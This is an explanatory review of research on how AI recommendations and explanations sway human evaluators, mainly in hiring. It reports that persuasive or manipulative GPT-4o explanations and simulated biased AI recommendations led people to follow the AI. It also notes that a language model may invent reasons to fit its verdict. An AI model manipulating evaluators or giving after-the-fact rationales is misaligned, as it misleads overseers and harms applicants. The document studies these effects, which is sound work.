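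Lane and colleagues' account of how evaluators used the narratives has changed more. For the 2024 draft, they recorded mouse clicks in three of the four sessions. Among people who saw narratives for objective rejections, those who clicked more overrode GPT-4 more often. Lane and colleagues took this as early evidence of a skill they called "AI interaction expertise", the ability to question and use what an AI produces, which they considered separate from knowledge of the field. They recommended that organisations train evaluators in this skill. They also hoped that a narrative contradicting someone's first impression would prompt more careful thought.

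By 2025 they were describing an "oversight paradox", in which reasons that should strengthen human judgment lead people to rely on the AI instead. They traced the extra agreement to how persuasive the narratives were and how consistent they were across the five questions. Evaluators seem to have treated a coherent story as a sign that the recommendation was right. Coherence is a poor sign of accuracy, because a model can misread an application in the same way on all five questions. In the 2026 version, as Wright quotes it, they conclude that narratives suppress productive overrides because persuasive text replaces independent checking.

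The click data are consistent with both the hopeful reading and the later one. An evaluator who already doubts a recommendation may click around to find grounds for rejecting it, so the clicking may not have caused the override. The analysis also covers all overrides, including overrides of good advice. People who clicked more were not always more independent. Among those who saw a subjective rejection without a narrative, people who clicked more were less likely to override it, perhaps because they looked for a weakness and found one.

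The timer makes the later account plausible. At about 240 words a minute, a 200-word narrative takes 50 seconds to read, a third of the available time. Yet evaluators with narratives took no longer to decide than the others. Those who read the narratives must have spent less time on something else, most likely the application. The 2024 draft contains little direct evidence of this, however. The number of clicks differed only slightly between the conditions, and clicks do not show what a person reads.

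### More persuasive reasons

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) directly varied how persuasive the explanations were. They recruited 320 people online, who each made 20 predictions with help from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Half the participants predicted whether students would pass a course, and half predicted whether adults in a census earned more than a certain amount. The student task, which included facts such as study time, health and the parents' education, resembles an admissions decision. Some people saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The others also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

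The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to lower accuracy, but they found no detectable change. People who saw explanations followed GPT-4o more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The model was right about 67 to 76 percent of the time, and by the override formula, following it more often in both cases can leave accuracy unchanged. A further analysis, not planned in advance, suggested that the more persuasive explanations slowed people down and made them worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

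Participants learned after each answer whether it was right. Recruiters rarely get such feedback, so participants had an unusually good chance to notice that a fluent explanation can accompany a wrong prediction. Their accuracy still did not improve. The extremely persuasive explanations used exaggerated and manipulative language that a vendor would probably avoid, but the neutral explanations did not help either.

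### Biased recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that bare recommendations are safe, even if narratives make people too compliant. In the study, 528 people chose candidates to interview for 16 occupations, from sales engineer to housekeeper. In each round, they had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates. The researchers matched work histories for quality and indicated race through names and memberships, such as an office in an Asian student union. They simulated an AI with no racial preference, a moderate one or an absolute one, and modelled the moderate preference on the behaviour of real language models. The AI's preferences matched common stereotypes about race and status in some rounds and reversed those stereotypes in others.

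Without AI, or with an unbiased AI, people chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. With a biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 percent of the time, whichever group those candidates belonged to. The study probably overstates how much recommendations usually sway people, because the candidates were equally qualified and people lost nothing by letting the AI break the tie. But near-ties are common when 400 people apply for 40 places. Because the candidates were equally qualified, reading a file more closely would not have exposed the bias, which shows up only when someone compares many decisions.

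Even people who considered the AI's recommendations poor or unimportant remained vulnerable to its bias in some circumstances. An implicit association test measures how quickly someone links a social group with an idea. Taking one before screening raised people's selection of candidates who did not fit the job's stereotype by 13 percent. This suggests that what people do before they screen can matter, though the test had a much smaller effect than the recommendations themselves.

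Wilson and colleagues did not test whether showing the AI's reasons would have helped. A narrative explanation might well have concealed the bias, as the reasons for Tamika Williams and Todd Baker did. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's prediction is more likely to expose it. Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl had earlier tested this kind of explanation. In their experiment, which Texas McCombs describes in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an AI read 134,436 short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants read biographies and could override the predictions. They did so 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gendered words such as "he" or "she" than when it highlighted relevant words such as "research".

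The additional overrides did not make their decisions more accurate. People reacted to reasons that looked unfair, but an AI can be right or wrong about someone's job whether it uses gendered words or only relevant ones. Similarly, a recruiter who sees that the AI deducted nine points for applicant 217's fourteen-month gap may override it out of indignation, whether or not the applicant can do the work. These highlights made people follow the AI less and the narratives at MIT Solve made them follow it more, but neither helped people choose the right recommendations to override. The recruiter may still be justified in objecting to an unfair criterion, but that objection is to the system and applies to other applicants' files too.

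### Whether expertise protects

At MIT Solve, narratives affected the 72 experts about as much as everyone else when GPT-4 recommended rejection. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that people with hiring experience responded differently to biased recommendations. Professional recruiters might still do better than students and online volunteers, but neither result suggests that they would.

MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that AI assistance improved novices' decisions most and brought them closer to those of experienced reviewers. This is compatible with the narratives swaying both groups equally, because novices had more to learn from the recommendations. MIT Solve has since deployed its own AI screening tool, which it reports halved screening time without lowering the quality of evaluation. Screening the more than 2,900 applications it received in 2025 by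 hand would have taken over 190 hours. MIT Solve also warns that persuasive reasons may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential.

The evidence for a difference between experts and lay people is better in medicine, where the right answer is easier to establish. In a study that *Nature Medicine* published on 4 August 2026, primary care physicians and people without clinical training judged images of skin conditions with help from AI. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the physicians resisted incorrect AI advice better than the lay participants did, and that they performed best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) concludes that explanations may do more harm than good in some situations.

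So the physicians' training protected them somewhat, but it did not make the explanations useful. Recruiters probably lack this protection, because they rarely learn whether a rejection was right.

In the skin study, the AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, but people did better when an image contained unusual features or irrelevant marks. If selection works similarly, evaluators should be most useful on unusual applications, such as that of a career changer whose experience fits no standard pattern. Narratives may do the most harm in these same cases. Lane and colleagues report tentative evidence that narratives lead evaluators to reject more of the unconventional applications with high potential.

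### When checking is cheap

In a 2022 paper on overreliance, Vasconcelos and colleagues found conditions in which explanations help. They reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. An explanation encourages checking only if verifying it takes much less work than doing the task unaided. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* explains this way why explanations failed to help in many earlier experiments. Those experiments often set easy tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive, where a person can read the review about as quickly as the explanation.

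In one set of experiments, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from an AI. Solving a difficult maze takes a while, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can see within seconds whether the route runs through a wall. On difficult mazes, explanations reduced overreliance on the AI. People also engaged more with explanations when they were easier to understand and when a right answer brought a larger reward.

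Selection only partly meets these conditions. The recruiter can check "no SQL on the résumé" with a text search in about ten seconds, or one hour for all 360 rejected applications. To check "a doubtful fit for the role", the recruiter has to read the résumé, which would take three minutes, or 18 hours for all 360. The stakes are also unequal, because applicant 217 loses a job if the rejection is false, while the recruiter usually loses nothing.

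Even when an AI's reason is easy to check, the check proves less in hiring than in a maze. A route through a maze is correct if it reaches the exit, but if the AI rejects an applicant for lacking SQL, finding no SQL on the résumé shows only that the AI read it correctly. The applicant might still learn enough SQL in a few weeks to do the job well. Unless the company requires SQL from the first day, the check can reveal that the AI missed a skill on the second page, but not whether it gave that skill the right weight. At MIT Solve, clicking was associated with more overrides only when GPT-4 gave reasons for an objective rejection, perhaps because those reasons cited something evaluators could look up.

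SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) compares two versions of a paper by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues. In their experiments, people caught 16.2 percent of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answers in fluent prose, and 37.5 percent when they saw only its estimate of how likely it was to be right. The first version called this a "persuasion paradox". The revision, from August 2026, dropped the phrase and reported that the differences between the four kinds of support tested fell just short of statistical significance, and that no kind was best for every task. SmarterArticles takes the combined evidence to mean that explanations help or hurt depending on whether the reader can check them.

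Showing a probability has some independent support. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was than when they saw the prediction alone. But an employer would first have to make sure that the AI's percentages were true probabilities. Lane and colleagues warn that GPT-4's were not, and that they reflected learned ways of expressing certainty.

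### Reasons on both sides

Evaluators also have more to check if the AI gives reasons against its own recommendation. *Evaluating the False Trust* (Biswas et al., 2026) compared several ways to explain a language model's answers. When people saw the model's reasoning, or an explanation produced afterwards, they accepted more of its answers, whether or not these were correct. Only arguments for and against the answer made people better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Giving both sides is close to what the friend Miller calls Prudence does, except that the AI still gives an answer.

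The 2024 draft of the MIT Solve study proposed direct explanations with references to the application for objective questions, and more tentative explanations with several perspectives for subjective ones. According to Okoone, the researchers now suggest testing narratives that give reasons both to accept and to reject an application. For applicant 217, the AI would have to mention the four years in stock control even though it recommended rejection. The recruiter could then consider whether that experience makes up for the missing SQL, which they might not do after reading a one-sided narrative.

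*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a different approach to the same problem, for people who have to tell AI-written text from human writing. Each explanation is a short instruction that begins "Look for" and names a feature of the text, but never reveals the answer. Readers have to return to the text to check for the feature. This format addresses a common problem, that people study the explanation instead of the material they should be judging. A version for the logistics company might read "Look for database work in the stock-control job". The recruiter would have to open the résumé to use it, which takes time on 400 applications but makes it harder to rely on the AI's prose instead of the applicant's record.

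## Should evaluators judge applicants before seeing the AI's reasons?

Judging first probably makes hurried evaluators less likely to follow wrong advice, but reading the AI's reasons afterwards can still lead them to abandon a good judgment. The MIT Solve experiment could not test this because its evaluators saw each narrative together with the recommendation. Other experiments have varied the order or made everyone judge first, though not with real applicants.

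### What evaluators lose by seeing the AI first

The usual worry is anchoring, which probably gets worse when time is short. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier research showing that people adjust away from the first figure they see, but stop adjusting sooner when they are in a hurry.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a standard measure of how far advice moves someone:

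weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

Suppose the recruiter gives applicant 217 a score of 70 before seeing the AI's 46, and then settles on 58. The weight is −12 / −24, or 0.5, which means the recruiter has moved halfway to the AI's score. The applicant has also dropped below the cut-off of 60. A high weight doesn't prove that the recruiter made a mistake, because a second opinion contains information and moving towards it can be sensible. But the company can calculate the weight only if the recruiter recorded a score before seeing the AI's. Otherwise, nobody can tell what the recruiter would have thought without it.

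Wrong AI advice can sway experts too. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI made them more accurate overall. But they gave its estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one, and about 7 percent of the time a wrong AI estimate led them to abandon a correct assessment.

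A ranking can also affect which files evaluators read. Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, warn that hiring managers who see a ranking first might look only at the applicants at the top. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) proposes a milder use of AI for academic hiring, where one post can attract well over a hundred applications. The AI sets the reading order, and the committee still reads every file. The usual alphabetical order can leave strong candidates until last, when readers are tired. But under the AI's order, the applicants it rates lowest are always read last, and if the committee knows that the order reflects the AI's ratings, a file's position is itself a recommendation.

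If recruiters see the AI's assessment first, the company also loses an independent second opinion. Suppose the recruiter and the AI are each right about 80 percent of the 400 applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 272 files and are right about 256 of them, or 94 percent. The other 128 files deserve a closer look. If the recruiter copies the AI, they agree on all 400 files but are right about only 80 percent, and the company can't tell which ones to check. In practice, recruiters and AI systems read the same résumés and probably share some mistakes, so even when the recruiter judges first, their agreement is weaker evidence than the 94 percent suggests.

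Some recruiters already see an algorithm's recommendations first. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, a system introduced in 2023 shows recruiters a list of recommended candidates before they continue with their own search, according to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). They can ignore the list, but they may already have seen who is on it.

### What judging first costs

The logistics company's recruiter would need 20 hours to judge all 400 applicants before seeing the AI's marks. A recruiter who sees the marks first might spend three minutes on each of the 40 files marked "advance" and half a minute on each of the 360 marked "reject", and finish in five hours. Judging first would then take 15 more hours, all spent on files the AI marked "reject".

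Whether those hours are worth paying for depends on how many of the rejections are wrong. If the AI has wrongly rejected 30 good applicants, careful reading is the company's best chance of finding them. If it has wrongly rejected two, the company pays for more than seven hours of reading per applicant found, and the recruiter may still miss them.

Recruiters who see the AI's output first save almost no time unless they then read the files less carefully, which is what supporters of judging first worry about.

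### A ranking before or after the evaluator's own choice

The experiment by Langer and colleagues comes closest to testing the order of human judgment and AI advice in selection. In a German laboratory, 122 people, most of them students, played a manager hiring sales staff. In each of five rounds, they chose one of six applicants, who introduced themselves in recordings of about a minute. One group had no help. Another saw an automated ranking before the recordings, with two applicants each in categories A, B and C. A third group chose first, then saw the ranking and could change their choice.

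| | No ranking | Ranking first | Own choice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose an A applicant, round 1 (percent) | 76 | 92 | 87 |
| Chose an A applicant, rounds 1 to 3 (percent) | 79 | 83 | 84 |
| Time taken, round 1 (seconds) | 423 | 442 | 466 |
| Time taken, round 5 (seconds) | 277 | 260 | 274 |
| Satisfaction with the decision, round 5 (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 5.74 | 5.93 |
| Rise in confidence about selecting staff (points on the same scale) | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

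The differences in decision quality and time were not statistically significant. The ranking may have helped a little in the first round. By the fourth, nearly everyone chose an A applicant with or without it, so the task had become too easy to show a difference. People who saw the ranking first saved little time. Langer and colleagues suggest that these people still wanted to check an unfamiliar system. In the second round, 28 percent of them chose someone outside the A category, although the ranking was correct.

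People who chose before seeing the ranking were more satisfied with their decisions, and their confidence in their ability to select staff rose more. The ranking confirmed their first choice in 84 percent of cases, and they seem to have taken this as feedback on their performance. This is harmless if the ranking is right, but if a recruiter and an AI make the same mistake, their agreement could make the recruiter more confident in that mistake.

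The ranking in this experiment was always right, so nobody could make a mistake by following it, and the experiment can't show whether judging first reduces overreliance. Langer and colleagues also varied the timing of a ranking, not of an explanation, so their results don't show whether it's better for recruiters to read the AI's reasons before or after judging.

### Reasons still persuade people who have judged first

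In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had everyone judge first and varied how much of the AI's reasoning people saw afterwards. Their 752 online participants acted as hiring managers, and about six in ten said they had some hiring experience. Each person judged 40 candidates, deciding on each one before and after seeing the AI's recommendation, and earned money for correct answers both times.

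For the first 20 candidates, participants saw ratings of education and experience, which the AI also had. For the other 20, they also saw a rating of personality fit, which represented what a manager might learn by meeting someone. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating. The formula that determined the right answers gave personality fit the most weight. The AI was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed. One group saw none of the AI's reasoning, another saw one line of argument, and the last saw three.

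| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same facts (percent) | Agreement with the AI, participants knew more (percent) | Accuracy gained from the extra fact (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 77.3 | 18.2 |
| Brief | 90.0 | 81.3 | 16.2 |
| Extensive | 90.7 | 81.7 | 15.0 |

Participants in every group rightly overrode the AI more often when they had information it lacked. But those who saw its reasoning overrode it less than those who saw only its recommendation, and they gained less from their extra information. Brief reasoning raised agreement with the AI about as much as extensive reasoning, so shortening the text did not solve the problem.

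This shows why judging first is not enough. The participants had already decided using everything they knew, so the AI could not have anchored that first decision, and they knew exactly which fact it lacked. Reading its reasoning still made them more willing to accept its answer. Similarly, the logistics company's recruiter might record "interview" for applicant 217 because the warehouse team's new software makes SQL less important, then read a well-written paragraph about the missing SQL and change the decision to "reject" despite knowing about the new software.

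The drop from 18.2 to 15.0 points probably overstates the damage. Reasoning had modestly improved decisions on the first 20 candidates, when following the AI was a good idea, so the people who saw it had less room to improve. The reasoning was also one-sided. To produce the extensive version, Chen and colleagues had a model turn Gemini's long working text into three reasons for its decision. Reasoning that included the AI's doubts might have been less persuasive. Because every group judged before seeing the AI's answer, the experiment can't show how much judging first protects evaluators, only that it doesn't protect them completely.

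*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports similar evidence from medicine. In its experiment, radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without AI predictions and the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen. When the AI's prediction appeared, the radiologists remained active but made less use of the history, especially in the cases where it should have helped most. Some of this was reasonable, because the AI made the image more informative, but the reduction was about 2.6 times what the researchers' statistical model could justify. The experiment varied predictions, not reasons, so even a bare recommendation may lead evaluators to make less use of what they know.

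Judging first had better results in another medical study, *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025), which had physicians think aloud as they made diagnoses. Those who received the AI's advice after an initial diagnosis did best, followed by those who received it along with the clinical information, and then those who received no advice. Physicians who judged first examined the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasons, and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Having to think aloud may have made everyone more careful than usual, and a recruiter with 400 files would probably not work that way.

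The two timing results are compatible. Yin, Ngiam and colleagues found that physicians benefit from seeing advice second, while Chen and colleagues found that people who have already judged may be better off without the reasons. The physicians may have gained from the reasons because they could check them against a patient's symptoms and test results. Chen and colleagues' participants had only three ratings per candidate and ten past decisions to learn from, so they had much less to check an argument against. Recruiters are somewhere in between, depending on how easily they can check the AI's reason.

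### When evaluators are in a hurry

The evidence on time pressure comes from outside selection. Swaroop and colleagues had 316 people solve logic puzzles by following rules to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, and otherwise a second-best or wrong one. Its explanation was a single fact that people could easily check.

With a timer on the screen, people who saw the AI first took 41 seconds per puzzle and accepted 59 percent of its wrong or second-best recommendations. Those who judged first took 55 seconds and accepted 44 percent. Their scores were similar, at 74 and 76 percent, so reducing overreliance did not clearly improve their answers. Without a timer, the order made no significant difference to speed or overreliance. Judging first reduced overreliance only when time was short, which is when an employer is least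 willing to spend the extra time.

Rosbach and colleagues also found that the AI's estimate influenced the pathologists more when they were under time pressure. They did not abandon correct assessments more often, but when they did abandon one, their final estimate was further from the truth.

Evaluators who have been rushed may not slow down right away when they get more time. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched a timer on and off. People who had worked with the timer kept roughly the same pace after it was removed. If recruiters behave similarly, a company that rushes them through 350 files and then extends the deadline can't expect them to take much more care with the last 50.

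A company might save time by requiring recruiters to judge first only where it helps most. People who often followed bad advice in the first half of the puzzle session tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis, judging first raised these people's accuracy on hard puzzles from 55 to 70 percent, while other people did about as well in either order. The logistics company could therefore require judging first only for borderline applicants and for recruiters who follow the AI too readily. But it would need test files with known answers to identify those recruiters, just as the researchers relied on knowing the puzzle answers.

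### Reasons on request or only on disagreement

When explanations appear only on request, recruiters don't have to read ones they don't need. The best-known test of this idea, however, hid the AI's suggestion as well as its explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. An AI identified this ingredient correctly in three quarters of the pictures. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to press a button to see them, choose an answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

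The button, the early answer and the wait did not differ significantly in their effects, so Buçinca and colleagues combined the results. When the AI was wrong, people in these three conditions chose its wrong ingredient 48 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for people who saw the suggestion immediately. Overall, the two groups found the right ingredient about equally often (57 and 56 percent), which implies that the first group used correct suggestions slightly less. On the pictures that the AI got wrong, people in the three conditions still did worse than people without AI, finding the right ingredient 27 percent of the time compared with 49 percent.

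The button in that experiment revealed the AI's whole suggestion. An employer is more likely to show "reject" and hide only the reasons, so the recruiter would already know the recommendation when deciding whether to press the button. Recruiters might then open the reasons when they doubt the AI, or when they want support for a decision they have already made, and some may prefer not to look at all. The meal experiment can't show which of these would happen.

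Showing reasons only when the AI disagrees with the evaluator fits how people already behave. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 283 people who predicted which university students would drop out, so that extra help could go to those who needed it. This resembles a selection decision, although the participants were not experts. They all chose first, then saw the AI's suggestion, in most cases with an explanation. When the AI agreed with them, they spent about half as long on its output as when it disagreed. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to pick the wrong answer. Of the people shown that explanation, 87 percent missed the instruction, and in all of these cases the AI had agreed with their first choice.

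So the company would lose little by hiding reasons that support what the recruiter already thinks. The remaining reasons are the most likely to change a decision, for better or worse. When participants in Spillner and colleagues' study disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 48 percent of the time if it was right and 34 percent if it was wrong.

In the logistics company example, the recruiter and the AI disagreed on 128 files, and each was right about 64 of them. At these rates, the recruiter would correct about 31 mistakes and abandon about 22 good judgments, raising the number of correct decisions from 320 to roughly 329. Written explanations did worse with people who had no previous experience of AI. These people switched to the AI's answer 77 percent of the time when it was right and 73 percent when it was wrong. A recruiter who switched at those rates would change 96 decisions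 and end up with only two more correct ones.

People who had taken longer over their first choice were less likely to change it. This could mean that they had good grounds for it or had become attached to it. Spillner and colleagues suspect attachment, and point out that judging first might make people reject good advice as well as bad.

Showing the AI's reasons only when it disagrees with the recruiter also hides the reasons for mistakes they share. If both penalize applicant 217 for the fourteen-month gap, they agree on "reject", and the recruiter never learns that the AI deducted nine points for it. There would be 16 such files among the 400 if their mistakes were unrelated, and more if their mistakes overlapped. An auditor would have to look for these files among the agreements. The arrangement also doesn't save the 20 hours, because the recruiter still has to judge every file first.

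### Timings that nobody has tested in real selection

No published experiment appears to have varied when evaluators see an explanation in real selection decisions. That leaves these arrangements untested with real applicants:

- reasons shown before the file, compared with reasons shown beside it;
- reasons shown after a recorded judgment, compared with reasons shown from the start;
- reasons behind a button, with the recommendation already visible;
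- reasons shown only when the evaluator and the AI disagree.

Existing field experiments have tested the effect of showing people the AI's output, but not the effect of when they see it. One of the two experiments in *Better Together* (2025) randomized whether recruiters saw a report on an applicant's AI-led interview when they drew up a shortlist. The hiring managers who later interviewed the applicants did not know which group each applicant came from, so their verdicts were a reasonably fair test of the shortlists. Researchers could test timing the same way, by giving some recruiters the report at once and others only after a first shortlist.

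*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, recommends randomised comparisons that include people working alone, AI predictions without reasons, and predictions with reasons linked to evidence. It also recommends recording how long decisions take and how serious the mistakes are. The logistics company could use its next 400 applications to run such a comparison and also test when to show the AI's output. For a random half, the recruiter would judge the applicant before seeing the output, and for the other half, the recommendation and reasons would appear with the résumé.

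That would soon show how much time each order takes and how often the recruiter decides differently from the AI. To find out which order produces fewer false rejections, the company would also have to interview a random sample of the applicants the recruiter rejected in each half. With only 40 interview places, each of those interviews would take a place from someone the recruiter wanted to see.

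## Which kinds of explanation do evaluators understand?

Recruiting professionals like a ranking screen better when it includes explanations, but most do not understand it any better, and some understand it less. The main evidence comes from Kalff and Simbeck, who tested 410 human-resources managers in Germany. Each manager first saw a copy of a vendor's screen without explanations, then a randomly assigned version that added feature importance, counterfactuals or general criteria.

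The managers rated how trustworthy, transparent, clear and useful each screen was, and whether they could act on it. They also answered yes, no or "you can't tell" to five factual statements about the screen, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills". Someone guessing at random would get 1.67 of the five right on average.

### Higher ratings, little more understanding

All three kinds of explanation raised the ratings. The average rose from 3.10 to 3.31 with feature importance, from 2.81 to 3.10 with counterfactuals, and from 2.85 to 3.11 with general criteria. Kalff and Simbeck also grouped the managers by how they rated their own AI literacy, including abilities such as explaining machine learning. Ratings clearly rose among managers with medium or high literacy. The rise among those with low literacy was not statistically significant, but only about 30 of them saw each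 kind of explanation, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

A higher rating is weak evidence that an explanation is good. *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems*, a 2024 study of recruiters, job seekers and company representatives, reports an experiment in which people's opinion of a system barely changed when it gave random explanations instead of genuine ones. Recruiters strongly preferred explanations in ordinary text, where errors of degree, such as "somewhat" instead of "strongly", are hard to notice.

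The next table shows the average number of factual statements that managers in Kalff and Simbeck's study judged correctly before and after seeing an explanation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Explanation added | Low AI literacy | Medium AI literacy | High AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
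| General criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

General criteria lowered understanding at every level of literacy. Kalff and Simbeck think the detail overwhelmed people. Counterfactuals lowered understanding among the managers who knew least about AI, perhaps because they had to reason about an application that did not exist. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, also found that lay people did not generally prefer explanations based on a contrast, such as counterfactuals, or find them the easiest to understand. Preferences varied with the person and the situation.

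No group in Kalff and Simbeck's experiment saw the plain screen twice, so tiredness could explain part of the drop in scores. It can't easily explain why general criteria did so much worse than feature importance, since both groups answered the same number of questions. The test also measured only whether managers could interpret the screen, so a recruiter who passed it could still follow a wrong recommendation.

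### The one large gain

The only group that improved much was the managers with high AI literacy who saw feature importance, and they started from an oddly low score. They got 1.98 statements right on the plain screen, while the other two high-literacy groups got 2.29 and 2.48. Random assignment should have made these groups similar. Kalff and Simbeck call the result astonishing and suggest that chance may have produced the difference.

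The low start accounts for only part of the gain. The three high-literacy groups averaged about 2.25 on the plain screen. Measured from that average, the gain is 1.10 instead of 1.37. The managers who saw feature importance also did better on their second screen than high-literacy managers who saw counterfactuals or general criteria, and that comparison doesn't use the plain-screen scores. Feature importance probably helped them, but the finding rests on about 45 people, which is too few to justify designing a recruiting system around it before another study has repeated it.

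In all three groups, managers who rated their own AI literacy as high understood the plain screen worse than those who rated it as low. Kalff and Simbeck see this as a sign of overconfidence. A company therefore can't rely on recruiters' ratings of their own AI knowledge to decide who should get the more complicated screen.

The version that helped was also simpler than most feature importance displays, because it showed which facts mattered but not how much. For applicant 217, it would list SQL, the employment gap and stock-control experience without the −14, −9 and +11. We can't tell from the experiment whether managers would have understood the numbers.

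### Calculating feature importance, and misreading it

The usual calculation comes from game theory. It treats the facts in a file as players who produce the score together, and each fact's share of the score is called a Shapley value. To find these shares for applicant 217, the program compares the applicant with another person, say one who knows SQL, has no employment gap, has worked in stock control for one year, and scores 58. It replaces that person's facts with applicant 217's, one at a time, and records how the score changes each time.

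The order of the steps can matter. For example, the AI might deduct 11 points for the gap if the applicant has little experience, but only 7 if the applicant has four years.

| Order in which the program changes the facts | SQL missing | Employment gap | Stock-control experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap before experience | −14 | −11 | +13 |
| Experience before gap | −14 | −7 | +9 |
| Average over all orders | −14 | −9 | +11 |

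The last row is what the recruiter sees. In general terms,

contribution of a fact = average over all orders of (score just after adding it − score just before)

The contributions always add up to the difference between the two scores, here 46 − 58 = −12. Real systems usually compare against many people from the data instead of one. They also try only a sample of the possible combinations, because the number doubles with each additional fact and exceeds a million with 20 facts.

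*Shapley Values*, a textbook chapter on the method, warns against reading a fact's contribution as the amount the score would change if that fact were different. A recruiter who wanted to disregard the gap might add nine points back and get 55. If the company ran the file again without the gap, the score would be 53, because the gap lowered this experienced applicant's score by only seven points. Adding back the 14 points for SQL gives the right score only because, in this example, the AI deducts the same amount whatever else is in the file.

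The contributions also depend on the comparison group. If the program compared applicant 217 with other warehouse workers, few of whom know SQL, the score would still be 46, but the deduction for missing SQL would be almost zero and the gap might be the largest deduction.

Even the direction of an effect can confuse people. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of explanations under European data-protection law, includes two charts for one rejected credit applicant. The facts lower the score from an average of 0.7 to 0.32 in the chart for "good credit" and raise it from 0.3 to 0.68 in the chart for "bad credit". Someone who mistakes one chart for the other will read every helpful fact as harmful.

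A more serious mistake is to think that a factor's weight shows what makes someone good at the job. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues demonstrate the problem in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, using simulated customers of a subscription service. Their model predicted that customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, although reporting bugs had no effect on renewal. Customers who needed the product most used it more, so they found more bugs and renewed more often. The model also gave weight to advertising, which had no effect either, because the simulated company advertised more to active users.

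The deduction for applicant 217's gap could have a similar origin. If the AI learned from the company's past hiring, and past recruiters avoided people with gaps, it would deduct points for a gap even if gaps made no difference to the work. The "−9" describes how the AI scores applicants and is not evidence that people with gaps make worse stock analysts.

### Calculating counterfactuals, and misreading them

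Interpretable Machine Learning, a university lecture course, adds the condition that a counterfactual should change as little as possible. To find one for applicant 217, a program could copy the file, change one fact at a time and run each copy through the AI. Removing the gap gives a score of 53, and the recommendation is still "reject". Adding SQL gives a score of 60 and changes the recommendation to "advance", so the program reports SQL.

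Removing the gap and adding a few more years in stock control could also bring the score to 60. Some programs return one counterfactual, while others return several or let the user choose. Someone also has to define what counts as a small change, for example whether learning SQL is a smaller change than gaining three years' experience. That definition determines which reason the recruiter sees.

A recruiter who sees only the SQL counterfactual may think that nothing else counted against applicant 217. The counterfactual leaves out the gap, which lowered the applicant's score by seven points, half as much as the missing SQL did.

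Counterfactuals also encourage people to see causes where the AI has found only correlations. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people about a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some learned which factors an AI had used to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. Others also saw counterfactuals, for example that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

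Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw the counterfactuals were more willing to recommend that Tom make such changes, but they did not see the factors as stronger predictors of salary. The counterfactuals changed their view of what would raise Tom's salary without giving them any evidence about it. In a second experiment, this effect was weaker among people who were warned that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes. A similar warning next to "With SQL, the recommendation would have been 'advance'" might stop some recruiters from concluding that SQL is what makes a good analyst.

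### Asking a language model for reasons can change its verdict

Asking a language model for reasons can change its recommendation, whereas calculating feature importance or a counterfactual leaves the original score unchanged. If the model gives its reasons first, they become part of the text it continues and so help determine the verdict. For example, once it has written that applicant 217 lacks the data skills for the role, it is more likely to recommend rejection. If it gives its verdict first, the reasons can't affect the verdict, but the model may generate reasons to fit it.

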